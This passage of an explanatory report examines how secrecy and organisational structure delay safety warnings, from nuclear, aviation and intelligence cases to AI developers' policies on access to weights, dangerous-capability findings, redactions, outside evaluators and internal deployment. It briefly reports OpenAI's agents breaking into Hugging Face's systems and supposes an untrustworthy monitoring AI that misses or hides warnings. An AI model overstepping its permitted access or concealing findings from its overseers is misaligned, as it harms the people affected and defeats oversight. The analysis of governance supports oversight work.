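Most of the failures in these organisations have close parallels in the secret ones.

| Failure | Without classification | With state secrecy |
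|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to decide | Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox; GM's committees | The Phoenix memo at the FBI; the control-rod finding before Chernobyl |
| A label or threshold made the matter look minor | "Level III issue"; "customer convenience" | The "routine" request to find Khalid al-Mihdhar |
| People received an instruction without the reason | GM's bulletin to dealers | Limits on the reactivity margin at Chernobyl |
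| A willing sender thought sharing was forbidden | No clear case | FBI analysts and the "wall" |
| A rule kept the recipient from reading | No clear case | Magic and the commanders in Hawaii; the sealed SARS report in Guangdong |

The bottom two rows depend on formal barriers. One test for such a barrier is whether two willing people could have solved the problem with a phone call. Dunn could have phoned a plant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued late into the night for a delay and overheard part of Mulloy's call to Aldrich. Custom required a contractor to go through Marshall, and interrupting might have damaged McDonald's career, but no law prevented him. By contrast, an officer in Washington who read Admiral Kimmel a Magic decrypt over the phone would have committed a serious security breach, even if both men had wanted the call.

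It is less clear whether only secrecy leaves people unable to know what to ask for. The operators at Three Mile Island had no idea that they should ask about Davis-Besse, and a Cobalt driver had no reason to ask about the ignition switch. Without classification, though, a general question might have worked. An operator who asked Babcock & Wilcox for every case of a stuck relief valve could lawfully have received an answer, while a wartime worker at Oak Ridge who asked what the plant made would have been refused.

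Outsiders can also rediscover an unclassified danger on their own. The Wisconsin trooper had a wrecked car to examine, and the Melton family's engineer could buy switches and compare them, so neither needed GM to release a document. Few people outside a secret programme can examine its equipment, so if a warning is lost inside the programme, there may be nobody outside who can rediscover the danger.

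These similarities affect how much anyone should expect from relaxing secrecy alone. In the earlier illustration, six gates that each pass 90 percent of warnings deliver 53 percent of them. Suppose a secrecy rule blocks a quarter of those at random, so that 40 percent arrive. Abolishing the rule would let 13 more warnings in every 100 arrive, while repairing all six gates and keeping the rule would let 35 more arrive. The comparison reverses if secrecy blocks most warnings, or if the ordinary gates already work well. The similarities do not show that secret and open organisations lose warnings equally often, because in both groups the inquiries followed disasters or near misses.

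## What happened when access was widened or a protected channel was opened

Audits and routine counts can show how often officials mark documents wrongly, how many people use a reporting channel, and how long complaints take to arrive. It is much harder to show that wider access or a protected channel prevented harm, because there is no record of accidents that were avoided.

### How much is overclassified

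*Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report to Congress, cites widely varying estimates of overclassification. The Information Security Oversight Office had estimated for over a decade that 1 to 10 percent of classified documents did not need to be secret. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only 10 percent of classification legitimately protected secrets. The commission doubted that anyone could produce a precise figure. Agencies counted decisions to classify, and one decision could cover a single page or several hundred.

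A single name or source can be enough to restrict a document, including a safety warning. One intelligence agency classified a memo about a family open day because the person who signed it worked under cover. Without the name, the memo would have been unclassified.

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general, the internal auditors of federal agencies, to check how their agencies classified information. According to Courthouse News, Congress was responding to the 9/11 Commission's finding that agencies had hoarded intelligence. Auditors from 13 agencies reported in 2013 and 2016, and their coordinating council, CIGIE, summarised the results in its *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts Under the Evaluation of the Implementation* (2019). The latest figures come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President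 of the United States* (2025).

| Audit | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | 70% had some discrepancy; about 10% were misclassified or overclassified |
| Energy, 2013 | 231 | 65% had marking errors, including wrong levels |
| State, 2013 | 34 | One was overclassified |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | None were overclassified, but only five had correct markings |
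| Energy, 2016 | 232 | 17 had major errors, such as overclassification |
| Information Security Oversight Office, five agencies, 2024 | 161 | 34% had errors or discrepancies |

The auditors compared the markings on a sample of documents with the rules. They looked for a classification level on each paragraph, the name of the person who classified the document, the source of the classification and a date for ending it. The most common fault in 2024 was a missing list of sources. A document can have that fault without being too secret, so the 34 percent is not a rate of overclassification.

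A document can also pass the check and be needlessly secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* points out that overclassification has no generally accepted definition, so the Defense auditors mostly examined procedure rather than whether the information deserved protection. Staff usually follow a classification guide, and if the guide is too cautious, a document marked correctly under it will be overclassified. The Oversight Office found at least one deficiency in eight of the nine guides it examined in 2024.

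Secrecy also hindered the audits. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General sampled 49 documents but lacked the clearances to check the sources of 33 of them. The 2024 inspections had a different weakness, since four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced. In the 1990s, the Defense Department and the CIA did over 80 percent of all classification.

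Some of the faults could delay a warning. The Defense auditors found inaccurate distribution markings that could restrict sharing unnecessarily, and noted that a reader who cannot see who classified a document will have trouble challenging the classification. At the State Department, an official had copied the markings from an old telegram onto a new one that contained nothing classified. CIGIE found no agency that had rewarded staff for accurate classification, and no inspector general reported a penalty for errors. But the auditors counted faulty documents, and nobody traced whether a fault had kept a warning from someone who needed it.

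Agencies reduced the number of officials who can classify information for the first time from nearly 5,400 in 1995 to 1,661 in 2024. This may have had little effect on the volume of secrets, because in the early 1990s 94 percent of classification decisions came from people reusing classified material or following a guide, which almost anyone with a clearance could do.

### More sharing, and two large leaks

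Agencies began widening access before September 2001. Starting in 1995, they moved an estimated 95 percent of the imagery from one kind of satellite system out of a compartment and down to Secret, according to the Moynihan Commission. This let military units use the imagery, since few of their members held a clearance above Secret.

The 9/11 Commission urged agencies to replace their culture of "need to know" with one of "need to share". In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence and a programme for sharing information about terrorism. In January 2009 the Director issued Intelligence Community Directive 501, which let cleared analysts search for reports they did not yet have permission to read. An analyst could then ask the agency that held a report for access, and the two sides could take a dispute as far as the Director. This made it easier for analysts to request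 reports that they would not have known about under need-to-know rules.

A bombing attempt that December showed, as the hidden-profile experiments had, that giving people access to facts does not ensure that anyone will combine them. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit on Christmas Day, but the bomb failed to explode properly and passengers overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had told the American embassy in Nigeria that he was worried about his son's extremism. The White House review found that most of the relevant intelligence was widely available to analysts, but they had not put it together. A misspelling of Abdulmutallab's name also led the State Department to think at first that he had no visa.

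Wider access also made larger leaks possible. The State Department had put diplomatic cables on a military network for material up to Secret, partly so that more people in other departments could use them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 documents from classified systems, including about 250,000 of the cables, and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning's job in Iraq required some of this material, but not that many cables from embassies around the world.

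The State Department cut the network's access to its cable database in November 2010, and the Defense Department stopped most users from copying classified files to discs and drives. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insiders who might leak. The harm from the leak is disputed. The general who had led the Pentagon's review testified in 2013 that it had found no specific case of anyone killed in reprisal. But some people who had talked to diplomats stopped trusting them, and it is impossible to count how many later conversations this prevented.

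Much of the risk of a leak comes from the size of the network. Suppose 500,000 people can use a database, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of copying all of it for an outsider. Over ten years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Limiting how much one person can copy would make a leak much smaller and still let a single warning reach all 500,000 people.

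Such a limit would have helped less against Jack Teixeira, who leaked far fewer documents. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer systems at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts. He posted secret reports, including some about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat service until his arrest in April 2023. His job required access to the systems, but he did not need to read the reports. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

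The Air Force's inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had given its technical staff intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The briefings contained more secret material than they needed for this purpose and made it unclear who was entitled to ask for what. Supervisors had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop. Some members of the unit deliberately withheld part of what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The secrecy rules required them to make that report, but they were reluctant to do so.

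After the leak, the Pentagon cut the distribution of some briefings and tightened control of the rooms where staff read Top Secret material. There appears to be no public count of the warnings that wider sharing delivered or that either round of tightening stopped. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, said in 2008 that the programme for sharing terrorism information had not defined its intended results. It removed terrorism information sharing from its list of high-risk problems in 2017, mainly because agencies had set up the systems and plans it had asked for. Sharing is therefore easy to undervalue when weighing the reforms, because the leaks are known but the number of useful warnings is not.

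### Tear lines and the duty to warn

Tear lines, the sanitised parts of secret reports, are one way to share warnings more widely. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2013) expected proper classification to let the Department of Homeland Security share more with state and local governments and private firms. That is reasonable, but the agencies do not seem to publish figures on how many tear lines they write, how many reach someone who can act on them, or how often recipients do.

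American intelligence agencies must consider a tear line when they learn of a threat to someone's life. ODNI's *Duty to Warn* (Directive 191) took effect in July 2015. Under it, an agency that has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victim is American. The target can also be a building, business or other location.

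The procedure has several steps:

- Any employee who finds such information must report it to their agency immediately.
- One senior officer decides whether it is credible and specific enough for a meaningful warning. A different officer should decide whether to waive the duty.
- If the duty stands, the agency writes down the threat and the reasons for warning, with an unclassified tear line where possible.
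- The agency delivers the warning in person or by another verifiable means, anonymously if that is the only way to protect its sources.
- It keeps a record of the warning, or of its reasons for not giving one.

An agency that finds a threat in another agency's report must notify the originator, which decides whether to warn the intended victim. The originator must then tell the other agency what it decided and did. In an emergency, the agency that spotted the threat can warn the victim first and notify the others within five days.

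An agency that is unsure whether a threat meets the threshold should warn the victim, but it can waive the duty if the victim already knows of the threat or there is no reasonable way to reach them. It can also waive the duty if it reasonably believes the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or if a warning would "unduly endanger" its staff, sources or operations. The directive gives victims no right to sue. It also covers only deliberate violence, so it would not require a warning about a fault in a reactor or a car, however many people were at risk.

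Outsiders have had trouble finding out whether agencies follow the directive. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, two press-freedom groups sued for records showing whether American agencies had warned him. The agencies released about 20 documents about the directive, which the groups collected in the Knight Institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*. But a federal appeals court ruled that the agencies did not have to say whether they held records about a threat to Khashoggi.

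Congress has since required better records of warnings to people inside the United States. A provision in the United States Code's *Title 50 War and National Defense* requires an agency head to notify the FBI Director immediately when the agency warns an American there, and the Director must keep a record of each notice. If the FBI published these records, they could provide the first reliable count of warnings, but they would not show how many warnings the agencies had waived.

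A few warnings have become public. On 7 March 2024, the American embassy in Moscow told its citizens that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings, including concerts. The US government also warned the Russian government, citing the duty to warn. On 19 March, President Putin publicly dismissed the Western warnings as blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The embassy had advised people to avoid crowds for 48 hours, so even someone who believed the warning might have stopped avoiding them before the attack.

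In December 2017, by contrast, Putin thanked President Trump for CIA information that the Kremlin said had helped to stop an attack in St Petersburg. This is better evidence of prevented harm because Russia arrested suspects before the planned attack and named the tip as a reason. But governments choose which successes to announce, so two known cases are weak evidence of how often such warnings work.

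### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a national reporting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA asked NASA to run it from 1976 because the FAA recognised that its own power to punish would deter people from reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report a hazard or mistake to NASA in confidence. NASA's analysts look for anything urgent, may telephone the reporter for details, and then remove identifying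 information before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard needs attention, they alert the body that can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported the event within ten days and the FAA had not found them in violation during the previous five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Confidentiality does not cover reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities.

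This design fits both explanations for the MUM effect, because the reports are confidential and go to an agency that did not cause the problem.

People use the system heavily. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. More recently, NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter reported more than 10,000 a month and over 2.3 million in total. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) quotes a projection of about 243 alerts for 2023, or roughly one for every 440 reports. Reports and alerts were both expected to be 52 percent higher than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's aviation.

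These figures do not show how dangerous flying is, because more reports could mean more hazards, more flights, or more people willing to report. The immunity also encourages pilots to report any small mistake that might lead to a penalty. Unlike a filed report, an alert shows that NASA told a responsible body about a hazard, but that body may not act. American airline travel has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted better collision and terrain warnings and better training in those years, so the reporting system's share of the improvement is unknown.

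Reports can also accumulate without leading to a change. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found from voluntary reports and Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) data that helicopters near the airport had triggered at least one cockpit collision alert a month from 2011 to 2024. The FAA already had the data, which were not classified, but restricted the helicopter route only after the collision.

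### Classified complaints to Congress

Intelligence employees who want to tell Congress about wrongdoing involving secrets must use an approved channel. A 1998 law, later extended, provides one for an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or legal violation in an intelligence activity. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. Some employees may also contact the committees directly, but they must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

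The August 2019 complaint alleged that President Trump had used his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. Its handling showed that the official responsible for passing on a complaint could delay it. The complaint concerned misconduct, not safety, but a classified safety warning could take the same route.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | An intelligence officer filed the complaint with Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general |
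| 26 August | Atkinson sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, as urgent and apparently credible |
| 2 September | The seven days ran out |
| 9 September | Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without describing it |
| 25 September | The committees received the complaint |

Maguire had consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not legally an "urgent concern" because it was about the President's diplomacy and not an intelligence activity. On that reading, Maguire had no duty to forward it. Atkinson disagreed but could not send the text to Congress himself. The complaint reached the committees 44 days after the officer filed it and 23 days after the seven-day deadline.

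Atkinson's letter of 9 September made the difference because it told the committees that the complaint existed, so they could demand it. Directive 501 similarly lets analysts learn that a report exists before they can read it. If a rule required the inspector general to notify Congress of every credible complaint, Congress would know when one had been blocked, without any secrets being revealed. Lawmakers who protect whistleblowers at AI companies must also decide who judges whether a complaint qualifies.

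The complaint led to the President's impeachment that December, but its effect on the conduct it described is less clear. The White House released delayed military aid to Ukraine on 11 September, two days after the committees learned of the complaint, but members of Congress were already pressing for the money.

### Timed release of software flaws

A public warning about a dangerous flaw in widely used software also informs attackers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure handles this conflict by telling people at different times. The finder first tells the manufacturer privately. The manufacturer prepares a repair, and the two then publish the flaw together so that users know to install the repair. If the manufacturer does nothing, the finder publishes anyway after a deadline, so the manufacturer can't keep the flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring the warning.

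The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally sets a deadline of 45 days, and Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, sets one of 90. If the manufacturer repairs the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days, because further secrecy mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

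Manufacturers usually fix flaws that are reported to them with a deadline for publication. Project Zero reported 376 flaws this way between 2019 and 2021, and manufacturers had fixed 351 of them, or 93 percent, by early 2022. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. Most of these manufacturers were large firms with their own security teams, so a small company that makes medical devices might do worse. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that publishing a flaw made a manufacturer nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. This suggests that the threat of publication is part of the reason manufacturers fix flaws.

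A security update protects only the computers on which it is installed, and releasing it can help attackers identify the flaw it fixes. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft about it after outsiders had obtained the agency's tools. Microsoft released an update on 14 March 2017. England's health service sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April telling its organisations to install it. On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world, disrupting about a third of the health service's trusts in England.

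The link between a warning and prevented harm is unusually direct in this case, because patched computers were protected against the flaw that WannaCry used to spread. Microsoft could not patch the flaw during the agency's long silence, but the affected trusts had received the warning at least two weeks before the attack and had not fully acted on it.

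## AI developers' written rules on who may know and who must be told

Companies that build the most capable AI models have security rules that limit who may see a model's inner workings or know about the research behind it. They also have safety policies that require staff to report a dangerous-capability finding (a test result showing that a model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm). The safety policies began as voluntary promises, and some laws now impose further duties.

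### Protecting weights and research

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 the most capable states when they make a theft their top priority. RAND also advised companies to give fewer people access to the weights.

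AI developers now use these levels in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 security for models that could automate AI research or replace the few specialists able to design new biological weapons. Security at that level should withstand the routine operations of leading state hackers. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone.

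Developers can restrict access to a model's weights without stopping safety warnings, because a tester can question a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic (2026) describes plans from October 2024 for research tools that work without direct access to the weights, and for temporary access that a colleague must approve. A report of the test results can circulate more widely than the model, because stealing the report doesn't give a thief the weights.

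Restrictions on research projects are a bigger obstacle. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI used "information tenting", which works like a compartment. While it was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. One person told the newspaper, "You either had everything or nothing," as quoted in McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. McKay adds that OpenAI later refined the policy.

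OpenAI had reasons to worry about theft. The US Justice Department had charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, and American officials were warning of more espionage. OpenAI also accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. McKay writes that the accusation accelerated the security measures, while OpenAI maintained that they were not a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. Tenting would do little against distillation, because a rival can collect answers from the public product, but it protects methods that those answers don't reveal.

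AI companies may restrict internal access to information more tightly as models become more dangerous. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends internal controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive and its most privileged engineers. These controls are meant to stop insiders from misusing the model, but they would also restrict the sharing of the findings that others most need to know.

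### The route of a dangerous finding

Suppose testers discover that a new model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The table shows which rules would apply to that finding under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
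|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it up? | In-house experts, in a Risk Report | Author not named; the results go into a Capabilities Report | Staff who test models against its danger thresholds |
| Who reviews it? | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | A corporate governance body |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person he designates | The governance body |
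| What does the board receive? | The report, the decision and the internal feedback | Whatever its safety committee asks for, plus general oversight | No set role |
| What do staff see? | At least 200 see the full report; others with regular clearance see a lightly redacted one | A summary on request, with limits for highly sensitive information | No set entitlement |
| What do outsiders see? | A redacted report, with independent review in some cases | Results for major releases, sometimes with outside testing | Governments may receive information about a serious unmitigated risk |
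| What may the company withhold? | Material covered by law or contract, trade secrets, dangerous details and private data | Material such as trade secrets and dangerous details | Proprietary and sensitive information |
| How can staff object? | By a named or anonymous report to a choice of recipients | Through the company's Raising Concerns Policy | No separate channel |

OpenAI's framework may soon change. In May 2026 the company still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting the framework, after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

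Under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group can accept that a model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper tests. A model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon counts as "High", so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A second document, the Safeguards Report, describes those safeguards, and the group advises whether they are adequate. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards.

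OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports, but the committee has to know what to ask for. A risk that develops suddenly can go to the group on a fast track, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no deadline for that process.

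Anthropic sends its board more information without waiting for a request. After the two executives approve a Risk Report, the company sends it, along with colleagues' criticism of it, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. NASA had no such rule before the Challenger launch. But Anthropic's directors normally learn of the criticism after the decision. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger.

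Publication can take longer. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before it appears. A finding that just misses that date could therefore go unpublished for about seven months. If an internal model's risks significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company has 30 days from recognising this to publish a separate analysis.

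### Redactions and outside reviewers

Readers of a redacted report cannot easily tell whether the missing part would have changed their minds. Anthropic discloses each redaction and tries to give a reason for it. It also relies on employees who see the full version to complain if the public one is misleading. Suppose each of 200 such employees has a 2 percent chance of noticing and reporting a misleading cut. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With ten employees, it is 18 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because these employees work for the same company and often own its shares.

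Independent review is required only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically and automated research is the probable cause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. The model in the biological weapons example could fall well short of it. Since April 2026, though, the trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer.

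Those reviewers would see everything except what the law forbids Anthropic to share or what it must withhold to keep its legal rights. Anthropic may not cut a passage merely because it is sensitive. The reviewers must keep confidential details secret but may publish their disagreements, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

In November 2026, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that summer, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent evaluators under a safety agreement. Depending on the task, they can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than readers of a published report get. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and their access can end when the contract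 does.

### Objections from staff, and what OpenAI's board did not hear

People are less likely to use a channel for objections if they fear the consequences. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and signing also barred employees from revealing that the promise existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the terms in Vox.

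Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He wrote that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained such terms and carried Altman's signature. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. At least one former employee, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

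A non-disparagement clause is broader than a duty to keep secrets. A former employee could break it by arguing in public that OpenAI was careless, even without revealing anything confidential. The clause therefore restricted people who no longer depended on the company for promotion and might otherwise have spoken more freely than current employees.

Anthropic's current policy rules out non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also bars the company from hiding the existence of any non-disparagement clause. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer. In March 2026, Anthropic published an informal process for employees to ask whether something might be a breach.

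OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a concern about possible violations. The company later described a separate route for incidents in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Any employee may propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The company's leadership appoints that group.

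Boards can also be left uninformed. Helen Toner was one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he returned and she left the board. On a podcast in May 2024, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused Altman of repeatedly giving directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, making it practically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

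OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, answered that an outside law firm had examined the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. He and another director, Larry Summers, later pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This is a fair reason to think the launch did not look like a major safety decision at the time, but it does not address the complaint about safety processes. The law firm's full report is not public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

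If Toner's account is right, the directors asked questions and received wrong answers, so a power to demand reports would not have been enough. They needed a second source inside the company. OpenAI's board now has a safety committee with a formal right to information, but under the 2025 framework that information still comes from the company's leadership.

### Can a safety team assess a project it has not joined?

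No step in the table begins until someone tests the model. A safety team outside the model's compartment cannot test it and may not know it exists. OpenAI's framework lets the Safety Advisory Group decide whether an unclear case falls under the rules, but the group must first hear of the case. The framework also limits access to systems and data by job and need-to-know, and does not automatically give safety staff access to every project. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant development decisions, but the published list of the officer's duties does not mention a right to enter any compartment.

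OpenAI employees' right to a summary has the same weakness. They must know enough about a project to request one, and the company may limit its answer when the information is highly sensitive, as its most secret work is likely to be.

Companies give some testers access to secret projects. OpenAI published safety results for o1 when it released the model in September 2024, so someone had tested it despite the limits on who could know about it. The risk of missing a finding is greater earlier, while a model is still in training or only employees can use it. Rules that give people either full access or none also suit testers badly, because testers need to question the model and know roughly how the company trained it, but can often do without the trade secrets that make it valuable.

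In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, Buck and Anders guess that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outside researcher knows and what the chief executive knows. They think an insider's knowledge is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. These are informal guesses from an outside safety research group, though some company staff gave estimates similar to the 2.5-month figure. If the guesses are roughly right, most employees are reasonably well informed about their own company despite compartments, but what they don't know could still include the one project with a dangerous result.

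Gossip fills some of the gap. Buck and Anders say they learn about one company from friends at another, and expect this to stop if AI progress accelerates sharply and the leading company becomes more secretive. Informal talk also helped OpenAI's board. In her 2025 biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey describes an employee stopping a director in a hallway to ask about an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had started testing in India without the required safety approval. Under a strict tent, that conversation would break the rules.

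In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A safety team could then question a project without having to discover it first. Whoever allocates the company's computing power could enforce the rule, because even a secret training run needs a great many chips. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and was still working on a framework to codify them.

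Monitoring could also reach across compartments. OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models produce during research, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would collect records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Like the analyst admitted to both compartments in the earlier illustration, such a system would have access to information that is otherwise kept separate. It would also put the records in one place, where a thief could find them all. If the AI that reads the records is untrustworthy, it could miss or hide a warning. Anthropic's policy acknowledges this danger for safety evidence in general.

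### Findings that stay inside the company

A finding may concern a weakness that other developers' models share, in which case their safety teams need it too. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, based partly on conversations with current and former staff, collects accounts of what companies keep to themselves. It quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Two of his former colleagues disagreed about why. Leo Gao thought OpenAI published most of its research on extreme risks, whereas Steven Adler recalled resistance to several projects that drew attention to those risks.

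Another former OpenAI researcher said it was hard to publish work that raised a policy problem without offering a solution. Such a norm would hold back early warnings in particular, since the person who first notices a danger often doesn't know how to fix it. The Financial Times reported a six-month embargo at Google DeepMind on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers described having more freedom to publish, limited partly by the time it takes to write a paper.

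The essay allows for innocent explanations, such as that researchers are busy, that some results would help attackers, and that a preliminary result could cause a false alarm. Its sample is small and informal. An agreement made through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a partial remedy. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The agreement lets a finding reach rivals' safety teams without becoming public, but it is unclear how binding it is.

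### Proposals for tiered sharing

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose a middle course between telling everyone and telling almost no one. They work mainly at Apollo Research, which later became one of OpenAI's four evaluators. They worry about internal deployment, when a company makes a model available only to itself, because the company could use it to speed up its own research while the public and the government know little about what the model can do.

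Stix and colleagues propose setting different levels of access to internal models according to what each person needs and, potentially, their security clearance. Before using a model internally, the company would write a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Cleared staff and relevant government agencies would receive this information. Two new bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, would supervise decisions and enforce the rules. The proposal draws partly on the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where companies must give safety information to selected people without publishing all of it.

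In the biological weapons example, every employee might learn that an internal model had crossed a danger threshold. The safety team could also see the test results and query the model, while only a few engineers could access the weights. This would replace an all-or-nothing rule with intermediate levels of access, and staff outside the project would at least know what to ask about.

The plan still depends on someone judging who needs which information. If the head of a project decides, he could give a critic the lowest level of access without breaking any rule. The overseeing board could prevent this by setting the levels itself. Requiring government clearance would create another problem, because AI companies employ many foreign researchers who could not easily get it, and some of them may be the people best able to recognise the danger.

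## Government testing of AI models under classification

When a government tests an AI model in a classified setting, it can find dangers that a company would miss, because government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that company engineers do not. But only people with a clearance are allowed to see the full result, so some of the people who could act on it may never receive it.

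### Nuclear secrets and the testing of Claude

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data includes information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and about producing the nuclear material they need. Other information is generally classified only if an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has released it.

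In 1979 the government applied this rule to a journalist who had worked from unclassified sources, and a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing his article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court settled how far the rule reaches.

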